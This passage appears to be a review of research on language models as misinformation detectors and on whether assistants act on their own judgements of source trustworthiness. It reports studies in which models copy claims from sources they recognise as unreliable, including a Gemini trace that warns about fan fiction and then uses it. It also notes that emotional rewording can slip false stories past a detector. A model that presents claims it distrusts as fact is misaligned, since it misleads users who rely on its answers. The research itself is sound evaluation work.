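A model's confidence seems least useful on difficult material. Wojtczak and colleagues found that older GPT models' confidence had a correlation of 0.72 with their accuracy when they analysed the content of posts, but only 0.33 when they judged the writer's intent. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models answering medical questions. Between a standard question set and specialist questions, Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.5%, and the AUC of its confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC on the specialist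 questions was 0.41, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A platform that relied on these scores would get the least help with the claims its detector misjudged most often.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from bad labels. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), relabeling correct answers that the benchmark had marked as errors raised measured accuracy by three or four points and substantially improved calibration. WhaVax's tie-breaking rule could cause the same problem. Better labels will not remove all overconfidence, though. In the same study's test of model-written biographies, average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, although only five claims were contradicted.

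### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Suppose a developer adds a warning about misinformation to a detector's prompt and recall rises. The detector may have become better at telling misinformation from acceptable posts, or it may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives discrimination as d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and the response criterion as c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]. H is the hit rate (here, recall), FA is the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), and z converts each rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion is positive for a detector that tends not to flag and negative for one that flags readily.

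| Invented detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.76 |
| Only more suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.76 |
| Better at discriminating | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.92 |

Both changes raise recall from 69% to 84%. But on the feed of one million posts, the detector that flags posts more readily would catch 1,500 more false posts and also raise about 190,000 more false alarms.

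The AUC in this table is the chance that a random misinformation post gets a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a prompt that lowered every credibility rating by the same amount would leave it unchanged. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and need different fixes. A detector with a good AUC but a bad criterion needs a new threshold, which should depend on how serious each kind of error is, while one with a poor AUC needs better evidence or training.

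*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts often changed how suspicious models were without making them better at telling model-written items from genuine ones. Three models rated the credibility of 250 items of each kind on a seven-point scale. With no added message, their AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.76. The team then added warnings, examples of misleading text or unrelated messages. On Llama 3.1 8B, two sets of examples and an unrelated message each moved the criterion, a measure of overall suspicion, by about 0.3 but changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

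An unrelated message lowered Gemma 2 27B's average rating of model-written items by 0.19 points and of genuine items by 0.30. A researcher who looked only at the model-written items could mistake the drop for better discernment. A simple warning did improve Gemma's AUC by 0.061, so prompts can help.

The model-written items are a weak stand-in for misinformation. Annotators checked 150 of them and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The AUCs therefore measure how well the models separated generated text from official guidance. This does not weaken the main result, that an added message can lower trust in everything.

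### Machine-written text, retold claims and changes of tone

A detector's test posts usually keep their original wording, but people paraphrase claims as they pass them on, and many now use language models to do it. In Chen and Shu's test, GPT-4 missed some falsehoods once they had been reworded this way. Fine-tuned detectors can make the opposite mistake and label true text as false when a machine wrote it.

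In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 4,084 false celebrity stories and trained detectors on these together with true and false articles by people. The large version of RoBERTa correctly classified 99.9% of the machine-written false stories and 78.0% of the human-written ones. When the team had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles, RoBERTa got only 24.2% of them right and called the rest fake.

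The training data explain this result well. Every machine-written article in them was false, so the detector could correctly label those articles "fake" just by recognizing ChatGPT's writing. When the team added paraphrased true articles to the training data, accuracy rose to 90.7% on true paraphrases and to 84.5% on human-written false articles. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites earlier work in which other detectors related to BERT also did better on GPT-written articles than on other fake news. A detector with this bias would be especially harmful now, because it would flag accurate posts by anyone who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

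Claims can also change in content as people retell them. *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) simulated this with 678 PolitiFact claims, split equally among true, half true and false. Over three rounds, a Llama model rewrote each claim from the viewpoint of a Democrat, a Republican or a moderate. From the second round on, its input included the earlier versions. The table shows macro-F1 for two of the detectors.

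| Detector | Original claims | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-V3-Large, fine-tuned | 71.7% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 68.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.3% |

DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, fell almost to the level of guessing among three labels. But the experiment probably overstates the damage. Rewriting a claim may change how true it is, so another Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned new labels by comparing each rewritten claim with PolitiFact's evidence. As a zero-shot detector in the same study, that model had a macro-F1 of only 61.2% on the original claims. Many of the new labels may therefore be wrong, in which case a detector's correct answer would count as an error. An automatic check of a sample of 300 rewritten claims also found that 23% could not be settled even with a web search.

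Nearly the whole drop in scores came in the first round. If gradual retelling had caused the errors, scores should have kept falling. In the first round, a model's longer and more complex sentences replaced human writing, and a model's labels replaced PolitiFact's. The study is good evidence that the detectors' scores do not transfer to this new set of claims, but much weaker evidence about how rumours evolve among people.

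In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness, trying to change only the tone. Each version kept the original's label. On 90 political articles from PolitiFact, the accuracy of ENDEF, an existing detector, fell from 88.9% to 73.3% for joy and to 82.2% for anger. On celebrity news from GossipCop, its accuracy changed less: it fell from 68.0% to 63.1% for joy and rose to 68.5% for anger.

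Accuracy hides the most interesting part of this result. ENDEF's accuracy and F1 on the PolitiFact articles together imply the following counts.

| Version | False articles caught (of 45) | True articles wrongly flagged (of 45) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Joy | 23 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Anger | 40 | 11 | 1.9 | −0.3 |

Joyful and angry tones both made ENDEF worse at telling true articles from false ones, but a joyful tone made it less inclined to flag an article and an angry tone made it more inclined to. It passed about half the false articles when they sounded joyful and flagged about a quarter of the true ones when they sounded angry. Someone spreading a false story could exploit the first error, and the second would affect people who are angry about something true.

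The prompt asked GPT-4o only to rewrite each article with the given emotion, and the team checked the facts in only some of the rewritten articles. A few angry versions of true articles may have become misleading, in which case flagging them was correct. This explanation is less likely for the joyful versions, because a cheerful tone would rarely make a false article true.

### What a useful evaluation reports

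A team choosing a detector for its own platform needs more than one score. These figures would let it predict most of what the detector will do:

| Figure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Base rate, with its margin of error | Expert labels on a random sample of the feed |
| Precision and expected flags per day | A trial run, with expert labels on a random sample of the flags |
| Recall, with its margin of error | Expert labels on a random sample of the posts it passed as well |
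| AUC, and the hit and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold | The detector's scores on labelled posts from the feed |
| Accuracy at each level of confidence, with ECE and Brier score | Enough labelled posts at each level |
| Results on new topics, unfamiliar sources and rewritten posts | Separate test sets, with labels that people have checked after any rewriting |
| Share of posts without a usable label | A count of refusals, abstentions and unreadable replies |

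Precision is one of the easiest metrics to measure. If experts check 200 randomly chosen flags and find 120 correct, the estimated precision is 60%, give or take about seven points.

The share of posts without a label matters because a detector can raise its accuracy by leaving hard cases unlabelled. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between answering more claims and making fewer mistakes on the claims answered. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.4% of claims and had an accuracy of 62.7% on the rest, which means it correctly labelled only 56% of all claims.

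## Connecting a classifier to an action

The people who build a pipeline decide which posts its detector checks and what happens at each score. If they choose badly, even an accurate detector can do more harm than good.

### One post, from intake to outcome

The invented post about Port Ellery's water plant claimed that the plant had stopped adding chlorine and that the council was hiding it. Suppose the post appears on a platform that checks any post that three users report. The third report arrives after ten minutes, and the post enters the pipeline. This rule keeps the number of checks manageable, but it can miss a false post in a group whose members all believe it.

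Next, a program selects the claims worth checking and keeps the one about chlorine, because people might act on it. If the program mislabeled the post as an ordinary complaint about the council, the pipeline would stop before the classifier scored it.

The classifier searches for evidence and estimates the probability that the claim is false. It finds only a notice from March, which does not show whether the claim is true, and returns 0.4. The platform's code compares this score with thresholds engineers have set. At 0.4, the code sends the post to a moderator and keeps it out of recommendations while it awaits review.

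The moderator finds Tuesday's test results, which show normal chlorine levels. The moderator could add a label that links to the results, rank the post lower so fewer people see it, remove it, or do nothing. The moderator adds the label. If the label turns out to be a mistake, people can still read the post, whereas removing it would have silenced a resident who had noticed a real problem.

### Setting the threshold

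The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post is false, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the post has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an average cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the platform should act when

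p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong label does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. At a probability of 0.4, labelling does 0.6 units of harm on average and doing nothing does 1.6. The threshold is low because a miss does four times as much harm as a wrong label. If removal were the only action, and a wrong removal did 16 units of harm, the threshold would be 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8.

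Human review adds a third choice. Suppose review costs 0.4 per post and the moderator is always right. Review then has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.1 and 0.6, which is why the Port Ellery post went to a moderator. The code can automatically label posts with p above 0.6 and leave those with p below 0.1 alone. If review cost more than 0.8, it would never be worthwhile.

The rule treats each score as the probability that a post is false, so it only works if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a detector gives 100 posts a score of 0.3, but only five are false. The rule would label all 100, causing 95 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, leaving the posts alone would do only as much harm as 20 false alarms. In the earlier example of one million posts, automatically labelling everything the detector flagged would cause 99,000 false alarms to prevent 9,000 misses.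 Those misses are only as bad as 36,000 false alarms, so the platform would do better without automatic labelling.

Someone still has to decide how harmful each kind of error is, and no formula can determine how bad it is to label a worried resident's post wrongly. The harm also varies between posts, since a false claim about drinking water can do more damage than one about a celebrity's wedding.

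### How errors build up

A pipeline can miss many false posts even if every step works fairly well. Suppose claim selection keeps 90% of the false posts, the classifier flags 80% of those, and moderators confirm 90% of the correct flags. The pipeline then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 65%, of the false posts.

| Stage | False posts remaining | Acceptable posts remaining | Share of remaining posts that are false |
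|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After claim selection | 900 | 20,000 | 4% |
| After classification | 720 | 2,000 | 26% |
| After human review | 648 | 200 | 76% |

Moderators clear most of the false alarms, which greatly improves precision. They cannot recover the 280 false posts that earlier steps dropped, because they never see those posts.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if developers measure each step on the posts that reach it. If they test the steps separately, the product is an estimate. The pipeline might do better than 65% if every step fails on the same difficult posts, because the losses would overlap. It might do worse if one step's mistakes cause errors in the next. For example, if claim selection misquotes a post, the classifier may give a correct verdict on a claim that isn't in the post.

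### What disaster responders need besides a verdict

Several systems published in 2026 for use in disasters estimate things that a true-or-false label leaves out, including how much damage a false claim could do. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) defines a false claim's severity by whether people are likely to believe it and how harmful it would be if they did. A false report that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World was believable but fairly harmless. A story that the storm had revealed trafficking tunnels under the park could do harm, but few people would believe it. The claim that hurricane survivors would have to repay $750 in federal aid was both believable and harmful, because it could stop people from applying.

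A platform could use a claim's severity to help decide how much weight to give a miss. If a false alarm has a weight of 1, the threshold would be 0.05 for a severe claim with a miss weight of 19, and 0.8 for a trivial claim with a miss weight of 0.25.

To test whether models can judge severity, Yao and colleagues had three people rate the believability and harmfulness of 600 false claims from Reddit posts about hurricanes and wildfires. GPT-5.1, given the same instructions and some labelled examples, matched the majority rating on believability for 91% of claims and on harmfulness for 72%. It matched both for 67%, close to the 66% expected if its errors on the two were independent. The best fine-tuned model matched both for 39%, but it was trained on fewer than 500 claims.

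GPT-5.1 had also extracted the claims, and the annotators found that at least 98% of the sampled claims were false. However, nobody measured how many false claims it had missed. It worked only on posts that earlier researchers had labelled as false information, so it would probably make more mistakes on an ordinary feed.

Even a true report may contain too little information for a rescue team to act on. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, score tweets from 0 to 6 by how many useful details each one gives, such as the location, access routes and number of people in need. Responders choose a cut-off, and the system forwards only tweets that reach it. The table shows results for Gemma 3, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

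| Type of tweet (total) | Cut-off | Tweets that should pass | Found by Gemma 3 | Forwarded in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent needs (1,651) | 4 | 18 | 16 | 97 |
| Urgent needs (1,651) | 3 | 159 | 151 | 642 |
| Injured or dead people (4,236) | 4 | 382 | 355 | 2,017 |
| Damaged infrastructure (6,045) | 4 | 377 | 301 | 1,241 |

GPT-4o's scores determined which tweets should pass. In a sample of 60 tweets, the scores matched one of the researchers' answers on 356 of 360 questions.

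Choosing a model involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold. For tweets about injured or dead people, Qwen3 forwarded 844 tweets and missed 91 useful ones, while Gemma 3 missed 27. Gemma 3 found 64 more useful tweets but also forwarded 1,109 more that were not useful, or about 17 for each extra useful one. It is the better choice if missing a useful tweet does more than about 17 times as much harm as reading a useless one, which seems likely when people are trapped.

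These results probably overstate how well the full system would work. A model is meant to sort the tweets by type first, but Molek and colleagues used human labels for that step so that sorting errors wouldn't affect the second test. For urgent needs, Gemma 2 had a recall of 82% and a precision of 9%. If Gemma 2 did the sorting, Gemma 3 would find roughly 0.82 × 0.89 = 73% of the useful tweets, and about 91% of the tweets it received would be of the wrong type. The score also doesn't measure truth, so a detailed but false tweet could get the highest score.

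During an earthquake, nobody may know yet which reports are true. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026), a model judges how plausible each tweet is, given official estimates of the shaking and damage. It rates plausibility from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system then writes up to four separate reports for analysts.

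| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Use in early briefings | Monitor or verify |
| Implausible | Check for a rumour or an unusual local event | Give low priority |

The March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar illustrates why it helps to keep implausible reports. It brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok but did little structural damage elsewhere in the city, so a system relying on regional estimates might have rated the first reports of the collapse implausible. If a filter had discarded them, analysts could have missed a real disaster that they would have seen had the system passed those reports on separately.

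Douglas and colleagues showed that the four reports often differed in content, but they did not show that the reports were accurate or helped anyone make better decisions. The dividing lines, at 3 for plausibility and 50 for confidence, were just midpoints. The model also gave many ratings a confidence of 100, so an analyst may not learn much from a high confidence score.

### How readers respond to a machine's label

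When the action is a label, its effect depends on the people who read it. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people health headlines with AI verdicts, other participants' opinions and an invented expert's opinion. When the AI was always right, participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by about one standard deviation. With GPT-3.5, which was right 80% of the time, the improvement was 0.37 standard deviations. A model that was right 55% of the time gave no benefit.

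The participants could not tell when the AI was wrong. GPT-3.5's correct verdicts improved their discernment by 0.73 standard deviations, and its incorrect verdicts reduced it by 0.76. But neither imperfect model changed participants' overall willingness to share true or false headlines.

A detector can also catch most falsehoods without helping readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave people ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, yet readers became no better at telling true from false. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which uses data from the same experiment, gives details that help explain this. ChatGPT recognised only 15% of the true headlines as true, called 20% false and was unsure about the other 65%.

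Readers believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had called them false, and believed false headlines more when it had said it was unsure. Unlabelled posts can also gain credibility when others carry warnings. According to the review of labelling research in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this happens even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A platform that labels only some false posts may therefore make the ones it misses more believable.

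AI labels may persuade people across political lines. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate political headlines. ChatGPT's assessments had similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives, while political bias ratings from the service Ground News were less persuasive to conservatives. The paper's title overstates the result, because Ground News raised perceived accuracy slightly more overall. The study also didn't measure whether the labels made people's ratings more correct, and persuasive labels from an inaccurate detector could make them less correct.

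Explaining why a post is misleading seems to help. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites research in which people trusted notes with such explanations more than simple flags. It also cites a study in which seeing such notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misinformation.

Labels may influence moderators too. If moderators tend to accept the classifier's label, they will clear fewer false alarms than in the table above. A platform could check this by having them judge a sample of posts before they see the score.

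### How X and Meta use labels in 2026

X lets language models write fact-checks but not decide which ones users see. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write and rate corrections, and AI accounts can now propose them too. X's developer guide requires each AI note to include a source link and classify the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Another field records whether the source is trustworthy. According to X's overview of the system, developers can also have a draft evaluated before submitting it.

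None of these labels puts a note on a post. X's code displays a note only if people who have often disagreed in the past rate it as helpful and the resulting score passes a threshold. AI notes can now be visible, although the developer guide still describes them all as invisible tests. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) pointed out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October, the six dominant AI writers belonged to X itself.

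Models also influence which notes people rate. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes models that select posts and reject draft notes to save raters' time. Human raters make the final decision, but they cannot approve a good note that a model has already rejected.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X for three months. X displayed 13% of its 1,614 notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. This gap doesn't show that the AI notes were worse, because they usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Politically moderate raters scored them about ten percentage points higher than human notes. However, these ratings measure helpfulness, and a note that looks helpful can still be wrong.

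Raters kept two mistaken AI notes from appearing, according to CJR. One said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a private citizen during his second term. But eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study in which the system failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the midterm elections. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree should keep out many bad notes, but it can also block or delay good ones.

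Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with its own Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote since that change. Meta's *Facebook Community Notes*, guidance on a University of Notre Dame course site, says that contributors decide which notes to write and how to rate them. A published note appears as a label under the post and does not stop anyone from seeing the post.

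A classifier's test scores are informative when fixed code or a person turns its labels into actions, as in the Port Ellery pipeline. If a platform knows the classifier's error rates on its own feed and what happens at each score, it can estimate how many posts the system will miss or wrongly label. That estimate does not depend on how the model would behave if it acted on the information itself. X's AI writers are an intermediate case, because the model chooses what to write but raters decide whether anyone else sees it.

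## Why a correct trust judgement may not shape what a model writes

Suppose someone in Port Ellery asks an assistant with web search whether the tap water is safe, and the search returns the invented post about chlorine. The assistant reads the post and writes its advice, usually without being asked to label the post.

### From a label to an answer

Classifier scores may not predict what a model writes as an assistant. A high score shows that the model usually gives the right label when someone asks for one. In a pipeline, a fixed rule acts on that label, but an assistant has only its training and its prompt, which may or may not make it leave out material that it would label untrustworthy. Two models with identical classifier scores could therefore write very different answers.

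Models may still use their own trust judgements when they write. The same network produces the label and the answer, so the two are probably related, but researchers have to measure the connection.

A simple formula shows why the connection matters so much. Let q be the share of false items that a model would call untrustworthy, d the rate at which it uses those items anyway, and t the rate at which it uses the false items that it would call trustworthy. The share of all false items that it uses is

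harm rate = q·d + (1 − q)·t.

The table gives some invented cases, all with t = 0.95.

| False items distrusted (q) | Distrusted items used anyway (d) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 14.0% |
| 99% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 99% | 70% | 70.3% |

Raising q by one percentage point lowers the harm rate by t − d points. Better detection removes more than half of the harm when d is 5%, but the same improvement removes almost none when d is 70%, and even a perfect detector would then leave a harm rate of 70%. If a platform's code blocks every flagged post, d is zero and the platform only needs to improve detection, but for an assistant, d is unknown until somebody tests it.

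The formula covers only false items, so a model that never used any source would have a harm rate of zero, even though it would be useless. A test therefore needs true items as well.

### Three tasks with good and bad sources

Ahdritz and Kleiman designed the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) to find out whether models act on differences between sources. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Some documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and the story site fanfiction.net, and others were rambling, conspiratorial pages with no known author. Each document had a matching source label, usually a web address. For one fictional disability institute, the encyclopedia entry gave a budget of $11 billion, while a short story about a mother waiting for paperwork mentioned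 $9.5 billion. Models could learn these figures only from the documents.

The first task asks a factual question that only an untrustworthy document answers, so the model should reply "I don't know". The second task adds a reliable document that gives a slightly different answer, which the model should use. The third task asks for a factual summary based on a reliable document and an unreliable one, which contain different information. The summary fails if it includes the fact from the unreliable document. All the prompts also contain irrelevant web pages and include the instruction to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy".

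The table shows error rates for four of the ten models. The figures for the second and third tasks are averages over the three reliable sources (Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia).

| Unreliable source | Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | Alone | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| 4chan | Contradicted | 11.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 4chan | Summary | 26.1% | 7.4% | 27.7% | 48.4% |
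| Fan fiction | Alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction | Contradicted | 26.3% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Fan fiction | Summary | 39.0% | 13.8% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| No known author | Alone | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| No known author | Contradicted | 14.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| No known author | Summary | 27.6% | 8.9% | 28.0% | 42.7% |

When only a dubious document contained an answer, most models gave that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the rest, but it still took figures from fan fiction 71% of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 3 27B failed every item in this task, and Gemma 3 4B failed at least 99%.

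The same models made far fewer errors when a reliable document contradicted the bad one. With fan fiction as the bad document, o3's error rate fell from 99.8% to 4.7%. Ahdritz and Kleiman infer that models recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying what is in front of them. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model can pick the better of two documents just by ranking them, but to answer "I don't know" it has to apply a minimum standard and then withhold a readily available answer. In signal detection theory, picking the better document mainly measures discrimination, while answering "I don't know" also depends on the criterion. An assistant may therefore do worst when its search finds only rumours, as in the first hours of the Port Ellery story.

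Summaries fall between the two because the documents do not conflict, so a model can include both facts without choosing. o3 was one of the best models at resolving contradictions, yet about half of its summaries used the fact from the fan fiction. Facts from Reddit appeared in 57% to 87% of the four models' summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source. Including the Reddit facts is less clearly a mistake, since the test's scheme treats forums as potentially trustworthy.

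Some choices also depended on document order, which should not affect a model that chooses by quality. Llama 3.3 70B was usually more accurate when the reliable document came first, and GPT-4o was often more accurate when that document came last.

### A warning followed by use

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged that a source was not factual but still repeated a claim from it when asked to summarise an invented agency using a Wikipedia article and a piece of fan fiction. Early in its reasoning trace, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", but that the story might still serve to illustrate activities such as grant programmes if another document confirmed them. No other document did, yet its draft said the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants", and the final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

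Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common failure, in which the model gradually stops taking its own warnings into account. In this trace, though, the warning did not rule out the claim, and the word "may" kept some of the doubt. But a reader of the summary could not know that "may" meant "a piece of fan fiction mentions this".

### Whether the models could rank the sources

The SMeL Test is evidence of a gap between judgement and use only if the models would have judged the sources correctly. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that every model they tested can judge them correctly when asked, but they report no test of this claim. Their direct evidence is Gemini's reasoning and explanations it gave in an experiment with real news articles.

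That experiment used 413 pairs of articles from the ISOT dataset, each with one article from Reuters and one on the same topic from an unreliable site. Llama 3.3 70B added a conflicting trivial detail to the two articles, such as a different colour for Colin Powell's shirt in each. Gemini's error rate was 24%, compared with 9.3% on the synthetic contradictions. When asked to explain its errors, Gemini usually wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, although it had not used that article to answer.

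However, Gemini's typical error here was to answer "I don't know", which counts as a hallucination in this test. It did so for 22% of the questions, so it can have repeated the unreliable site's detail for at most about 2%. In these cases, the model's stated judgement failed to guide its answer, but the result was too much caution rather than the repetition of falsehoods it had recognised.

It still seems safe to assume that these models would call fan fiction a poor source for a federal budget. If so, q is close to 1 and the error rates in the table are rough estimates of d. For o3 and fan fiction, d would be nearly 100% when the story is the only source, about 50% in a summary and about 5% when a reliable source contradicts it. Because a model's d varies with the situation, a developer has to measure it in the situation where the assistant will work.

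### How far the SMeL Test can be trusted

The wording of the prompt probably raised the error rates in the first task. Only one document was relevant, so the instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources could reasonably mean using the best source available. The prompt also required models to write only the answer, so they could not reply, as a careful person might, that the only figure comes from a short story.

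The invented subjects could have had a similar effect. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models sometimes suspected the information was fictional. A model that treats the exercise as fiction has little reason to prefer an encyclopedia to a story, and may answer as if taking a reading test.

Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers. It probably made few mistakes when comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a document influenced a summary is harder. In the summary task, any mention of the unreliable fact also counted as an error, even if the summary presented it as a rumour.

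None of these problems easily explains the results of the contradiction task, in which GPT-4o chose wrongly or abstained on about a fifth of the questions even though a better answer was available and the instruction was clear. The newest model tested dates from spring 2025, so the test is limited evidence about current models. The 2026 studies use different tasks, so they show whether the problem persists but not how much these scores have changed.

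### Ratings and the use of ratings

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured both how models judge real news outlets and how they use figures attributed to those outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numeric answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named outlet had given a figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a wrong one between a third and three times the true value.

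The models barely distinguished between outlets. How far a model moved from its first answer had an average correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings, and a correlation of 0.07 with its popularity. When a reliable and a less reliable outlet gave the same figure for the same question, models moved further for the reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time.

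To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41, so part of the problem was poor judgement. How far the models moved their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so the ratings affected the answers, but only partly.

The team compares that 0.46 with a maximum of 1, which is too strict. Even a model that used its ratings perfectly would score below 1, because how far it should move also depends on how far the new figure is from its first answer, and the questions use different units. A fairer test would compare two outlets on the same question, using the model's own ratings of them.

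A more basic objection is that the models had only a user's word that the outlet had published the figure. The team tested this objection with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini by telling them that a web search had confirmed the source, or by presenting the claim as a search result. The results were similar.

Newer models did not make better use of sources. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, more than any other model, but its correlation with outlet reliability was 0.032, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 seems to resist false claims mainly by knowing the right answer. That knowledge does not help with a new event, when an assistant most needs to weigh its sources. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), also scores detection and reliance separately, but on models from 2024.

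### Preferences that repetition can reverse

Models do rely more on the type of source when nothing else separates two claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts.

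The team also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the two were significantly opposed. These reversals tended to involve models whose behaviour was already unusual, such as two that favoured younger people in their answers but older people when asked. A stated preference therefore usually indicates which source a model will favour in its answers, but exaggerates how strongly.

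Even a clear preference for government sources was easy to reverse. When a prompt contained the same table twice, both times from the same social media account, every model favoured it over a conflicting table from a government agency. When a single copy listed two accounts as its sources, the models still favoured the government's table. The models were swayed by repeated text rather than by the number of people behind it. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that reads search results, because many websites copy the same false story.

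Schuster and colleagues also let the models choose "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 4%, so, as in the first SMeL task, they nearly always gave an answer when they should have given none. However, the models had to choose immediately, without reasoning, which may have made this worse.

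### A flaw that models find when asked to look

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides some of the evidence on newer models. The models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave their own estimate. One source, the analyst, described a sound method but supported the result with an impossible statistic. In a chat about customer retention, the statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A real interval would be more than 50 times as wide. In a chat about disease, the statistic was a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to agree that closely.

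The table compares what happened in the chat with how often models identified the flaw when asked to review the claim on its own. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. If all four had equal weight, this share would be 25%.

| Model and subject | Flaw identified alone | Flaw questioned in chat | Influence with no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
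|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, retention | 100% | 15.4% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retention | 100% | 29.4% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, retention | 100% | Not available | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, disease | 96% | 1.7% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
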